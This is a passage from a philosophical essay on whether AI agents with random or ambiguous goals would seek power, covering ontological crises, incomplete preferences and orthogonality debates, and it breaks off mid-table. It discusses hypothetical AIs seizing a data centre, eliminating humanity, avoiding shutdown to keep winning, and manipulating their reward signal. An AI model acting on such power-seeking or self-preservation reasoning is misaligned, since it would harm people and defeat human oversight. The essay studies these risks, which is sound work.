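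Tarsney says an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes, and he defines this precisely in four ways. Under the simplest definition, inclusion, one situation gives an agent more power than another if the agent can do everything it could do in the other and something else as well. Inclusion is strictly convergent. For example, suppose the possible outcomes are a red, a green or a blue light. In one situation, the agent can only toss a coin between red and green. In the other, it can toss the coin or choose red. An agent that prefers red to green gains from the extra option, and any other agent loses nothing. If half of agents prefer red to green, and agents choose at random when they are indifferent, 75% of them will choose the situation with the extra option.

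A stronger kind of power gives the agent more influence whichever light it prefers. Suppose it can give any one light a 60% chance, leaving 20% for each of the others. More computing power would let it raise that light's chance to 80%, leaving the others 10% each. Every agent that prefers some lights to others would gain from this, so this kind of power is absolutely convergent.

Tarsney adds that agents would accept a small enough risk to get such power. The largest risk they would accept depends on the goal. An agent that wants only the red light would raise its chance of success from 60% to 80%, so it should accept up to a 25% risk of complete failure. An agent that is happy with red or green would go from 80% to 90%, so it should accept a risk of only up to about 11%.

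His other two definitions cover situations that lead to different outcomes. They compare how much influence the agent has, regardless of which outcomes it can influence. If relabelling the outcomes would make one situation's range of results fit inside the other's, an agent with a random goal is at least as likely to choose the larger range as the smaller one. If the smaller range would fit inside the larger one without touching its edge, the agent is more likely to choose the larger one.

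These definitions give some support to the items that Gallow couldn't recover. A dead agent can't affect anything, whereas a living one could get roughly the same results by doing nothing, or different results by acting. Free information can't reduce the range of results available to an agent, because the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney makes a similar but more cautious case for money, energy and computing power, because the assumption that they help with every goal is an idealization.

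Gallow would object to comparing a dead agent with a living one that does nothing, because his agent could care about whether it is alive. He also points out that power is easy to make useful by definition. If it means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then it is useful in the same sense as free birthday candles. Having more options can also have drawbacks, since an agent has to spend time considering them and others may resent its advantages. Tarsney concedes that his simplest results are elementary and that most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others.

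### Why power can't always predict a choice

Tarsney proves that, under his assumptions, no complete ranking of situations, one that covers these trade-offs as well, can be even weakly convergent, because different goals call for different kinds of power.

Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. It can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the others at about 8.3%. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other nine equally should rule out the one it hates, because raising the chance of another would still leave about an 8.3% risk of the bad one. But an agent that wants only one of the ten should raise its chance to 25%, because ruling out another outcome would leave it at only about 11%.

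Tarsney calls these agents easy to please and hard to please. A random agent's likely choice depends on which type is more common, and we can't infer that from not knowing its goal. Two distributions over goals can both treat every outcome alike and still lead to opposite predictions.

An act that leads to a situation with a higher power score can still be the best act for only a minority of goals, as the earlier example with three final states showed. This is true even of a score that ranks every situation, such as the average over random goals used in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

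The prediction becomes more reliable near what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can always get its favourite outcome, so no other situation can be better for it. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent with a good chance of gaining it and poor prospects otherwise may take large risks. Tarsney contrasts this with a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't control everything and seeking more power is often dangerous.

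An agent can have even absolute power without taking power from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza. But agents that want different things and won't defer to one another can't all have this power, so at least part of the power one gains is power another loses. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power would also try to disempower others.

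### Goals that need little

If a bounded goal is easy to achieve, nearly all possible histories usually satisfy it. Gallow's assumptions make such goals extremely unlikely, because if there are many histories with independent utilities, about half will be better than average and about half worse. Tarsney's assumptions allow such goals to be rare or common.

In the game with five prizes, suppose waiting carries a tiny penalty and only one prize will satisfy the agent. For 80% of goals, the first prize is the wrong one, so the agent should wait on the first day. Now suppose four of the five would each satisfy it. For 80% of goals, the first prize is good enough, so the agent should take it and end the game. The agent has the same choices in both cases, but in the second, most goals favour having fewer choices later.

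Power could appeal even to an easily pleased agent if gaining it required no sacrifice. Tarsney's result about influence in every direction applies to any agent that can't already guarantee an outcome it likes, including the broom that is 99.9% sure its cauldron is full. But absolute power could improve the broom's chance of success only slightly, so it would justify only a tiny risk of failure. Tarsney makes the same exception for agents whose prospects are already very good. Power can therefore appeal to all these agents when it requires no sacrifice, even if some of them would risk very little to get it.

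### What counts as a typical goal?

"Most goals" has a definite meaning only once we choose how likely each goal is. Mathematics doesn't determine that choice, and different choices give very different answers even for the simple dial.

If a typical goal is one drawn at random from all possible goals, we still have to decide what the goals are about. If they are about final positions from −20 to 20, the agent needs the upgrade for 85% of targets. If they are about complete histories with unrelated utilities, the upgrade's extra reach gives it no advantage. Both methods represent ignorance, but about different things. If the question is whether an agent would use power to bring about results, it is better to draw goals about results, though this leaves out agents that object to seeking power in itself. Tarsney suggests that an agent we know nothing about is as likely to be averse to power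 as attracted to it.

We could instead give more weight to simple goals, meaning those with short descriptions. This fits the standard examples better than unrelated utilities do, because a short description leaves out most details of the world, so similar histories get similar utilities. "Turn the dial as far to the right as possible" is simple and always favours the upgrade, since 20 is further than 3, but "Leave the dial at 0" is just as simple and never requires it. So simplicity alone doesn't favour power, and the result depends on how many simple goals are open-ended.

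Adding a limit such as "ten" or "by noon" to a goal makes its description longer, so each bounded goal may be less likely than its open-ended counterpart. But there are many possible amounts and deadlines, so bounded goals could still be common as a group. Which descriptions count as short also depends on the language they are written in. We have more reason to expect simple, open-ended goals if designers have to give the AI a formula to maximize, such as the total time people spend watching videos. Thorstad argues that we shouldn't assume a superintelligent agent would need to receive its goals in such a primitive form.

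"Typical goal" could also mean a goal like the tasks people actually set. Most such tasks are limited and need little beyond what the agent already has. In the dial example, they would be targets between −3 and 3, which don't require the upgrade. In this sense, most goals would favour just doing the task, much as with the quart of milk.

But people also ask for things that are hard to achieve. Suppose 95% of tasks are like delivering the parcel and 5% are like finding the difficult proof. A single-minded agent facing a 20% risk of being stopped would have a reason to take over a data centre only if its task were among the 5%. Most goals would then give an agent no reason to seize power, but a million agents with such tasks would include 50,000 that had one. People would probably also give the hardest tasks to the most capable agents, which are the most likely to succeed in a takeover. Tarsney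 points out that even an uncertain tendency could be a serious risk, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

The task an agent carries out is also not necessarily its final goal. Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that we should treat an AI's goals as random unless someone has designed them carefully. But he thinks it is reasonable to object that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing. To find out how much more likely, he calls for empirical research into which goals, if any, AI systems will have.

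## Why is even "make paperclips" ambiguous?

The arguments so far mostly assume that an agent's goal assigns a number to every outcome. But people state goals in words, and even a phrase as short as "make paperclips" leaves many of those numbers undecided. A goal is ambiguous if it has several precise readings that rank some outcomes differently.

### Staples, clamps and clips that no one can use

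In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) asks what would count as a paperclip for a machine whose goal is to make as many as possible. Do staples count, or C-clamps? Does a clip count if it is only 20 nanometres long and can't hold anything we would call paper, or if it is so flimsy that it would snap on first use? Does a simulated clip count in a simulated world? Does an ordinary clip count if no one will ever use it, because the machine is turning all the paper and people into more clips?

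Someone ordering a box of paperclips can ignore the question of how small a paperclip can be, but a maximizer can't. An ordinary paperclip is about 3 centimetres long, or 1.5 million times as long as a 20-nanometre one. Shrinking it to that size in all three dimensions would reduce the steel needed by a factor of roughly three billion billion. If such clips count and the machine can make them, it has no reason to make larger ones. An agent that wants only a million paperclips could then make them all from a speck of wire.

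Petersen points out that the machine would be much less threatening if an object had to have some chance of being useful to count as a paperclip. This is true up to a point. The machine would then have a reason to keep people alive, since a useful clip needs paper and someone to use it. But if it still aimed to make as many useful clips as possible, it would have no reason to leave people free, and it might fill the world with paper and keep them busy clipping it.

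A programmer could answer some of these questions in advance, but Petersen expects that many more would remain. Giving the machine a sample and asking for more things like it doesn't solve the problem, because the request doesn't specify which similarities matter. The sample has a shape, but also a history and a particular pattern of dust on its surface.

He concedes that designers might be able to specify one type of paperclip exactly, by giving its alloy, shape and size, each within some tolerance. This would settle what counts as a paperclip, but a more precise goal isn't necessarily safer. A superintelligence that maximized the number of such objects would still be a serious danger.

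### What an instruction can leave open

It's unclear whether staples count as paperclips, because the concept of a paperclip has vague boundaries. Learning more about staples wouldn't settle the question, because people have never needed to use the word "paperclip" precisely enough to decide.

An instruction can also omit a parameter, such as how many paperclips to make, by when, or at what risk. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the example of tennis, where winning a match, winning by a certain margin and winning within a certain number of minutes are different goals. Missing parameters matter more than any ambiguity about staples for predicting whether an agent will seek power, because they determine whether its goal is bounded or open-ended. "Make paperclips" could mean "make ten by noon" or "make as many as possible". Someone who asks for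 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis probably won't mention which risks the agent may take to find it.

Sometimes the words are clear enough but don't match what the speaker wants. Petersen repeats two examples from earlier writers. A superintelligence told to make us smile could paralyse our facial muscles into a smile, and one told to maximize smiles could fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. A sharper definition of "smile" might exclude the molecules, but the paralysed faces could still count. The speaker wanted people to be happy and mentioned smiles only because happy people tend to smile.

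Finally, a concept may stop fitting the world as the agent learns more about it. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines an AI whose goal is to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first, it tries to make people more compassionate and increase church attendance. Then it gains a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that there are no souls. Nothing in its new picture of the world, not even a borderline case, corresponds to what it was supposed to maximize.

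### A corridor that turns out to be longer

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this kind of problem an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of objects and states it uses to describe the world. Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, it may find that atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them. Its utility function was complete for the old model but doesn't apply to the new one.

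De Blanc proposes translating the new states into old ones. Let U be the old utility function, and let φ (phi) be a rule that matches each new state s with an old one. The new utility of s is then U(φ(s)). If the match is uncertain, φ gives a probability for each old state, and the new utility is the average of the old utilities weighted by those probabilities.

De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end, so the fourth square has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. Most people would say that it should now stand on the fifth. De Blanc allows that it might, less plausibly, stop on the fourth, since the corridor is longer than it expected.

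To find φ, his method ignores the names of the squares and compares how the two models behave. It looks for φ together with a second rule that translates old states back into new ones. A good pair of rules lets the agent use either model to imitate the other. For example, the agent should be able to translate its position into the old model, predict the effect of a step there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same answer as the new model gives. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see. De Blanc's program started with random rules and gradually adjusted them to reduce the total disagreement. The best of ten runs produced this translation:

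| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

Only the fifth square translates into the old right end, so it gets a utility of 1 and the others get 0, which matches intuition.

The answer is less obvious if the agent had instead wanted to stand on the third of the four squares. That square was both third from the left and next to the right end, but in a corridor with five squares these are different places. De Blanc's translation gives the new third square a utility of about 0.5 and the new fourth square a utility of 1, so the agent would stand next to the right end. But the old goal didn't favour either reading. It became ambiguous only when the agent learned more about the corridor, because in the old model both readings meant the same square.

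In a post about de Blanc's paper, Colthurst (2013) gives another case in which an old goal fits more than one new goal. An agent thinks a line has ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and wants to be as far to the right as possible. It then discovers that there are a hundred, numbered 0 to 99. If each group of ten new positions translates into one old position, the agent gains nothing by moving from 90 to 99, even though 99 is farther right. Colthurst would prefer a utility that rises smoothly with every step. A commenter replied that de Blanc's translation uses probabilities, so it could smooth out the jumps. Even so, the old utility function doesn't determine how smooth the new one should be. Colthurst thinks designers need to give the agent further preferences about translations, such as for simple or symmetrical ones.

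De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it needs too much computation for large models.

Agents may face this problem even if they never discover new physics. The LessWrong page *Ontology identification* discusses an AI that has to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four others. If its designers knew about atoms but not nuclei, the AI might later have to redefine a carbon atom as one with six protons. It would then have to decide whether to count carbon-14, which has the same number of protons and forms the same bonds but has two extra neutrons. According to the page, an AI would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it made such a discovery, and this could raise the same problem. A delivery agent might similarly start by treating each database record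 as one parcel, then learn that two records can describe the same box.

### Does a goal have to specify every particle?

Tegmark goes further, arguing that a well-defined goal would, quantum effects aside, specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. But physics may have no well-defined end of time, and if an AI achieved the arrangement earlier, it typically wouldn't last. A function that rated every possible arrangement would have to cover more than a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) of them. Most would contain no stars, planets or people, and human experience gives us little idea how to rank them.

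He concludes that, of the goals we can currently program, only those about physical quantities, such as energy, entropy or the arrangement of particles, are guaranteed to stay well-defined as an AI becomes more intelligent. He sees no reason to think that any of them would protect humanity. People are unlikely to be the best arrangement of matter for any such goal, so an AI pursuing one could probably achieve it better by eliminating us.

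De Blanc's temperature example suggests that even physical quantities can lose their definitions. An agent that defines temperature by the movement of atoms may lose that definition when its theory of physics changes. Tegmark's guarantee therefore seems to require quantities that will remain defined through every later improvement in the AI's theory, and we can't be sure which ones will.

His argument is most convincing for goals that cover the whole future of the universe. He accepts that ordinary tasks, such as winning a chess game or driving legally to a destination, can have clear goals because their context and time horizon are known and limited. The same is true of "Make ten paperclips in this workshop by noon", since an agent with that goal rarely has to decide what a paperclip would be in a world without paper. Limits in time and place can therefore make a goal less ambiguous as well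 as easier to achieve.

Tegmark may also be asking for more precision than a goal needs. The essay *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* rejects the assumption that an agent must derive its utilities from complete physical descriptions of the world. An agent could assign utilities directly to events it can think about, such as there being a paperclip on the desk. It would have to keep these utilities consistent with one another, but not evaluate whole universes. The agent wouldn't have to redefine "paperclip" if it learned that the desk consists of quantum fields.

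A reviewer of the essay agreed that changing ontologies are a real problem but thought this approach was only a hint of a solution. Someone still has to explain what language the agent uses to describe events and how it revises the utilities of those events as it learns. The approach also seems to work better for some concepts than others. Paperclips exist whatever they are made of, but an AI whose goal is to send souls to heaven still has a problem if there are no souls.

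### Whose ambiguity is it?

An AI can have a precise goal even when its instructions are ambiguous. Suppose a factory manager tells an AI to make paperclips, but training has given it the goal of increasing the number on the factory's production counter. The instruction leaves unclear whether staples count, but under the AI's goal they count if they increase that number.

An agent's goal can also be ambiguous only to an observer. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse running through a maze toward a piece of cheese. It might want that particular piece, any cheese, or anything that would stop it being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. Each of these goals could lead it along the same path. We could replace the cheese with something else and watch what the mouse does, but each test would rule out only some of the possibilities. The CoinRun agent raised the same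 problem because the coin was at the end of each level.

Examining the agent's internal workings may not settle the matter either. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, notes that we don't know how to work out what a system values from its computational states. A related difficulty, described in *Ontology identification problem* on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, is that designers might know exactly what a diamond is but not how to find the diamonds in an AI's model of its surroundings.

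Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that we can't measure goal-directedness objectively, and that any measure of it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. The mouse example doesn't establish a conclusion that strong, because two mice could want different things even if we never ran the test that would distinguish them.

The agent's own goal is ambiguous only if it doesn't determine how some outcomes compare. A fully specified utility function rules this out. Suppose an agent gives a utility of 1 to each steel clip at least 25 millimetres long, 0.4 to each staple and 0 to each simulated clip. The agent can compare any two outcomes by adding up these numbers, even if we find them arbitrary and don't know what to call the goal. It would give up two staples for a clip, but not three, and it doesn't need to decide what a paperclip really is.

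An agent with a clear goal can still be uncertain about facts, such as how many paperclips are in the warehouse. Bostrom's agent keeps recounting its million paperclips because of this kind of uncertainty, so a clearer goal would not stop it.

To rule out ambiguity permanently, the utility function has to cover everything the agent might come to believe. De Blanc suggests that designers could define utilities for one model they understand and translate them into every other possible model before switching the agent on. They could instead define the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, because its possible inputs stay the same when its model changes. He finds the input-based approach unsatisfactory because people care about changes in the world, and an agent whose goal is the signal may try to manipulate it.

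An agent can also avoid an ontological crisis by keeping its old ontology. *Ontology identification* describes an imaginary diamond-making AI that can consider only universes in which atoms are the basic ingredients. When it sees evidence for quantum physics, it concludes that an enormous computer built from such atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to its camera. It then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains the computer. The designers wanted diamonds in our universe, so they would find this result bizarre, but the AI's utility function never became ambiguous.

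### Probabilities and gaps

One way to represent an ambiguous goal is to give each reading a probability of being the right one. Petersen (2020) describes a version that Bostrom adapted from a proposal by Daniel Dewey. If the agent is 3% confident that utility function U₁ is right and 17% confident in U₂, it evaluates each outcome by 0.03U₁ + 0.17U₂ + ..., with a term for each remaining reading. It can then maximize expected utility as usual.

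What an agent does can depend heavily on how it compares utilities across readings of its goal. Suppose it wants as many paperclips as possible. It is 99% sure that only clips that can hold paper count, and it gives a 1% chance that any object with the right shape counts. It can make either 1,000 ordinary clips or a million tiny ones that can't hold paper. If each clip that counts is worth 1 on either reading, the ordinary clips are worth 1,000 and the tiny ones have an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. The agent therefore makes the tiny ones, even though it is almost sure they are worthless.

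Now suppose the agent rescales the utilities so that the best available result is worth 1 on each reading. The ordinary clips are then worth about 0.99 and the tiny ones 0.01, so it makes ordinary clips. The agent can't tell from the words "make paperclips" which scale to use. A limit on the number of paperclips would avoid the problem in this case, because an agent that needed only 1,000 could make ordinary ones and succeed on either reading.

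This method also assumes that one reading is correct. In an example of Bostrom's that Petersen discusses, an AI's final goal is to realize the values described in a sealed envelope. As the AI learns more about the person who wrote them, its beliefs about the contents change but its final goal does not. The AI has a definite goal and is uncertain about a fact. But if the person who asked for paperclips never thought about staples, and would answer differently depending on the question's wording, there may be no fact about whether staples count. It is then hard to say what a 30% probability that they count would mean.

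Incomplete preferences may represent that situation better, because they leave some outcomes unranked. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (2013), give the example of someone who has no preference between a picnic and bowling. If the tram fare to the picnic rises by ten cents, the picnic becomes slightly worse, but the person may still have no preference. If they had considered the two equally good, the higher fare would have made them prefer bowling. Having no preference is therefore different from considering two things equally good. A single utility function can't represent this difference, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

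We can apply this to an ambiguous goal by saying that an agent prefers one outcome to another only if the first is better on every reading of the goal. Compare 100 paperclips with a mixture of 90 paperclips and 50 staples. The 100 paperclips are better if staples don't count, but the mixture is better if they do, since it is then worth 140. So the agent leaves the two unranked, and adding one more paperclip to either side wouldn't change this. It still prefers 100 paperclips to 90, because 100 is better on both readings.

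Bales and colleagues argue that an act is rationally permissible if its consequences are no worse than those of the alternatives, whatever the world is like. Neither the 100 paperclips nor the mixture is worse than the other, so the agent may choose either.

An agent with this freedom can lose money over a series of choices. Starting with 100 paperclips, it could swap them for the mixture, pay a small fee to add one paperclip to the mixture, and then swap the improved mixture for 100 paperclips. It would be back where it started, minus the fee. Each step seems permissible, yet the agent can repeat the cycle until it has nothing left to pay with, much like Omohundro's traveller between Memphis, New York and Chicago. Bales and colleagues suggest that an agent might avoid this by sticking to a plan or taking its past choices into account.

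People disagree about whether incomplete preferences would last. In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents* on LessWrong, one side expects agents with incomplete preferences to make commitments that fill in the gaps. A critic replies that this argument covers only one decision rule, which is to refuse any trade that looks worse on at least one of the agent's utility functions. That rule would prevent the cycle of swaps, but it can lead to other bad plans, and agents might use a better rule without completing their preferences. If agents do tend to fill in the gaps, one with an ambiguous goal could end up with a precise goal that no one chose.

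## Must an agent settle what its goal means before acting on it?

An agent can do a great deal in pursuit of a goal before deciding exactly what the goal is. This weakens the argument that the ambiguity of ordinary goals might protect us. On that argument, an agent that doesn't know what counts as a paperclip may be unable to pursue paperclips at all, or may have to think so hard about why people want them that it ends up with a better goal.

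### Can a vague goal guide an agent?

In a 2013 debate on LessWrong, one critic argued that an agent needs a coherent and specific goal to decide which means are useful and to judge whether a change to its own program is an improvement. On this view, an agent can do neither if its goal is too vague for it to tell success from failure. The critic contrasted chess, where the rules define winning, with mathematics, which has clear rules but no definition of winning.

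Sharadin also points out that arguments for instrumental convergence need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. On a probabilistic account, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. This account works for a goal like making ten paperclips by noon, but if nothing settles what would count as success, success has no probability that an act could raise.

The critic also thought the supposed drives were themselves vague. The critic argued that "acquire resources and use them efficiently" is at least as hard to define as winning at chess, so programmers who could make an AI do that could surely make it play chess and nothing more. The critic compared the feared AI to a self-driving car that reliably avoids wrecking itself but somehow runs over as many people as possible.

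This last argument is weak, because no one has to program an instrumental goal. Omohundro's chess robot can work out from its goal and a few facts about plugs that it needs electricity. The argument about vague goals is harder to answer. The critic's opponents replied that a goal is whatever outcome a system tends to bring about, so a system either has a definite goal or has none. Someone objected that, by that definition, volcanoes would have goals too.

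A participant in the same debate offered a better test, involving two machines that paint everything blue. Someone installs a button that would alter people's brains so that everything looks blue. One machine presses the button and stops painting, while the other ignores it and keeps painting. The participant was more willing to say that the first machine had a goal, because it changed its methods to keep producing the same result. If both machines had been ordered to "make everything blue", the order would have left open whether things had to be blue or only look blue. Each machine acts on one of these readings without needing to have considered the question.

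The critic is right about goals that rank no outcome above another. A machine that has to make everything entirely red and entirely blue will fail whatever it does, so more paint won't help it. But "make paperclips" does rank outcomes. On every sensible reading, 100 steel clips are better than 90, and an agent that knows only this already has a reason to get steel.

People often pursue a goal before deciding all its details. *Rational Powers in Action III*, a philosophical essay on instrumental rationality and indeterminate ends, uses the example of baking a cake, which takes a series of smaller actions over time. A baker can buy flour and heat the oven before deciding whether to ice the cake, because she needs flour and a hot oven either way.

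### Knowing what people meant

Another argument in these debates is that a superintelligence would interpret a vague goal correctly. People deal with vagueness by trying several interpretations and choosing the one that makes the most sense. Even a mapping program, which understands very little, usually takes you to the restaurant you meant. It would be strange if a superintelligence whose whole goal was the sentence "Make people happy" couldn't work out that we don't want our faces paralysed into smiles.

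The standard reply is that the AI would work out what people meant and might still not care. Understanding what they meant gives an agent a reason to do it only if the agent already wants to do what they meant. We know roughly why natural selection made us hungry, but we don't think about that before eating, and knowing it doesn't make us want to have as many children as possible. Similarly, a man who discovered that he was a robot, built by a scientist for the scientist's own ends, would probably judge those ends by the values he already had rather than adopt them.

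The critic answered that people resist in such cases because they have many other goals, including a dislike of serving someone else's purposes. An AI with only the instruction to make people happy would lack that dislike and would try to carry out the instruction as correctly as possible.

Whether an agent must settle what its goal means before acting on it depends on where the ambiguity lies. If an AI's final goal is to do what its instructions were meant to achieve, then it has to interpret them, and greater intelligence helps it do so. If training has instead given it the goal of raising the number on a production counter, it has nothing to interpret. It can know exactly why the factory's owners wanted paperclips and use this knowledge only to predict what they will do.

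So the reply shows only that an AI might not care what we meant. People first made the argument about machines whose designers write the utility function by hand and leave something out. Language models instead learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and further training rewards them for responding as people wish, so what they care about, if anything, depends on how training works.

### Learning a goal by making it coherent

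Petersen makes the more ambitious argument that an agent can't separate working out what its goal means from working out what to want. He begins with a puzzle he calls Hume's dilemma. An agent can learn an instrumental goal by checking whether it serves a further goal, as mining does if it provides steel for paperclips. But a final goal serves no further goal. If the paperclip machine revises its final goal for a reason, then the standard that supplied the reason was its real final goal. If it revises the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything.

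Yet people do seem to learn what they want. When Scrooge comes to value good company over money, we think he has improved, not just changed. Happiness is so vague a goal that it gives him almost no guidance on how to live, even if we insist that he always wanted it and has only found a better means to it. Petersen concludes that there is no sharp line between choosing a means to a vague goal and deciding what the goal is.

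He draws on specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning consists of making overly abstract goals more precise. The standard for doing this well is coherence, or how well all of an agent's beliefs, goals and plans fit together. Coherence can guide an agent's reasoning without being one more thing the agent wants. A paperclip machine can't coherently both require and forbid clips shorter than 20 nanometres, so it has to find some way to choose. It also can't coherently aim to make clips from a material it believes doesn't exist. Its goals also affect its beliefs, because a machine that could make more clips from a lighter metal has a reason to study metals.

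Petersen thinks that the main proposals for teaching an AI a complex goal already work somewhat like this. In one proposal, the agent gives each possible utility function a probability of being the right one. It then uses its beliefs to decide what it wants, and uses what it wants to decide what to learn. Training an agent with rewards may also lead it to search for coherence. A machine rewarded whenever its camera shows a pile of paperclips could learn to stare at a photograph. Several different reward signals would be harder to fake at once, but the machine would then have to balance them against one another. Petersen admits that the first proposal needs an impossible amount of computation, and that no one knows how to tell the agent what makes a utility function the right one.

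This argument does not yet favour humans because, as Petersen acknowledges, a tyrant who wanted to maximize suffering could be perfectly coherent. So he adds an argument about agents over time, based on an example from Derek Parfit and Sharon Street. Hortense cares about pain normally, except that she never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. To save a little on anaesthetic, she schedules a painful operation for next Tuesday. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will care and cancel, so she would have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. She seems more like two people in conflict than one person with an odd preference. According to Petersen, a coherent agent has to be able to expect its later selves to cooperate with its plans.

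A program's later self is often hard to identify, because programs can copy themselves, split or exchange memories with other programs. Following a remark of Bostrom's, he suggests that a shared goal unites the earlier and later stages of such an agent. The paperclip machine directs its successors toward its own goal, so it should also recognize that its predecessors directed it toward theirs. Those predecessors include its human designers, who wanted paperclips for holding paper, so the machine will specify its goal as making useful ones.

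Even if the designer was a mad scientist who wanted to turn everyone into paperclips, she too got her goals partly from others, and the machine will find no clear boundary between her goals and those of the rest of humanity. It therefore has to make its goal cohere with everyone's, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

The hardest step to accept in Petersen's argument is the one from successors to predecessors. A machine can expect more paperclips if it gives its successors its own goal, but it gets no more by adopting its designers' purposes. It can treat those purposes as a fact about its origins, as the man built by the scientist would. In Petersen's defence, an agent with an unfinished goal isn't yet in a position to dismiss anyone's purposes as irrelevant to it, and its designers' intentions are a natural place to look for the missing details. But coherence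 doesn't require it to look there, because a much shorter rule, such as "any bent piece of steel counts", would remove the contradictions just as well.

Petersen calls this the best story he can concoct, and puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He accepts that the story doesn't cover an AI with a goal simple enough not to need teaching. He is inclined to doubt that a superintelligence could have such a goal, because what a goal is may depend partly on the range of means an agent could use to pursue it, but he doesn't rely on this doubt.

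### Could a dangerous AI fail to question its goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI catastrophe fails because its premises use "intelligence" in two different senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis, that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal, is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end.

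They ask how a program that plays a board game could become dangerous. An ordinary chess program can't consider anything outside the board. To think of bribing its opponent or seizing a power station, it would have to look beyond the game at its wider situation. People can do this, but they also use the ability to question what they are doing. An adult playing against a small child may realize that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

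Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Pessimists expect it to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but not to realize that some things matter more than winning at Go or that it is better to keep a promise than to break it. If the machine can recognize that electricity is relevant to its game, what would stop it from recognizing that its goal might be a bad one?

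Their examples don't all support them equally well. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. But the general revises only an instrumental goal, since she wanted to win the battle for the sake of the war. Even the adult who lets the child win may have cared about the child's enjoyment from the start.

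Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal but would rarely change it. Suppose a paperclip maximizer considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. Switching would produce fewer, so it keeps its original goal.

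A machine whose goal is to maximize paperclips would change that goal if doing so produced more paperclips. In one example, a more powerful AI captures the machine and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the machine refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor finds. If the machine agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine agrees because that results in more paperclips.

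Häggström responds to the idea that the Go machine can't have certain thoughts by distinguishing the ability to consider a claim from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence makes it less likely to believe it. If "better" means "leading to more victories at Go", the machine will correctly reject the claim that keeping promises is better when it makes no difference to the games. If "better" means something else, such as following the Ten Commandments more closely, the machine can accept the claim without changing what it does.

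He concedes that most of his reply would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and feel compelled to act on, though he doubts there are. His assumption that a machine can keep a bizarre final goal would then be false, and Müller and Cannon would be right that a superintelligence wouldn't stay a single-minded paperclip maximizer. People still might not be safe, since an objective morality need not favour our survival.

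This reply works well for an agent with a fully specified goal, but less well for one with an ambiguous goal. Häggström suggests that people change their goals more easily than his machines because we lack a clear view of what our final goals are, if we have any. We try out one aim after another, and other people easily influence us. An AI with an ambiguous goal would resemble us in this way. It could still reject ecosystem preservation, since that produces fewer paperclips on every reading of its goal. But it couldn't use its goal to decide whether staples count, because if it judged by either reading, it would choose that same reading. The ambiguity therefore gives the agent a real question to reflect on, but only about which of its existing readings is right. If none of them gives any weight to people, this reflection won't lead it to care about us.

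### Means that serve every reading

An agent that hasn't decided between several readings of its goal can still compare plans by how well they do on all of them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that a means that serves one of an agent's goals doesn't necessarily serve the whole set. For example, survival could help with one goal and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. Similarly, a means that serves one reading of a goal may defeat another.

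Suppose an agent's goal is to make paperclips, and it scores each plan from 0 to 1 on each reading of that goal. It can work with what it has, which scores 0.6 on every reading. It can buy more steel, which raises every score to 0.7. Or it can displace the people who live nearby and use their land and materials, which scores 0.9 on most readings but 0 on the reading that a paperclip must be usable by people. Let p be the probability the agent gives to that last reading.

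| Plan | Score on most readings | Score if clips must be usable by people | Expected score if p = 0.2 | Expected score if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work with what it has | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
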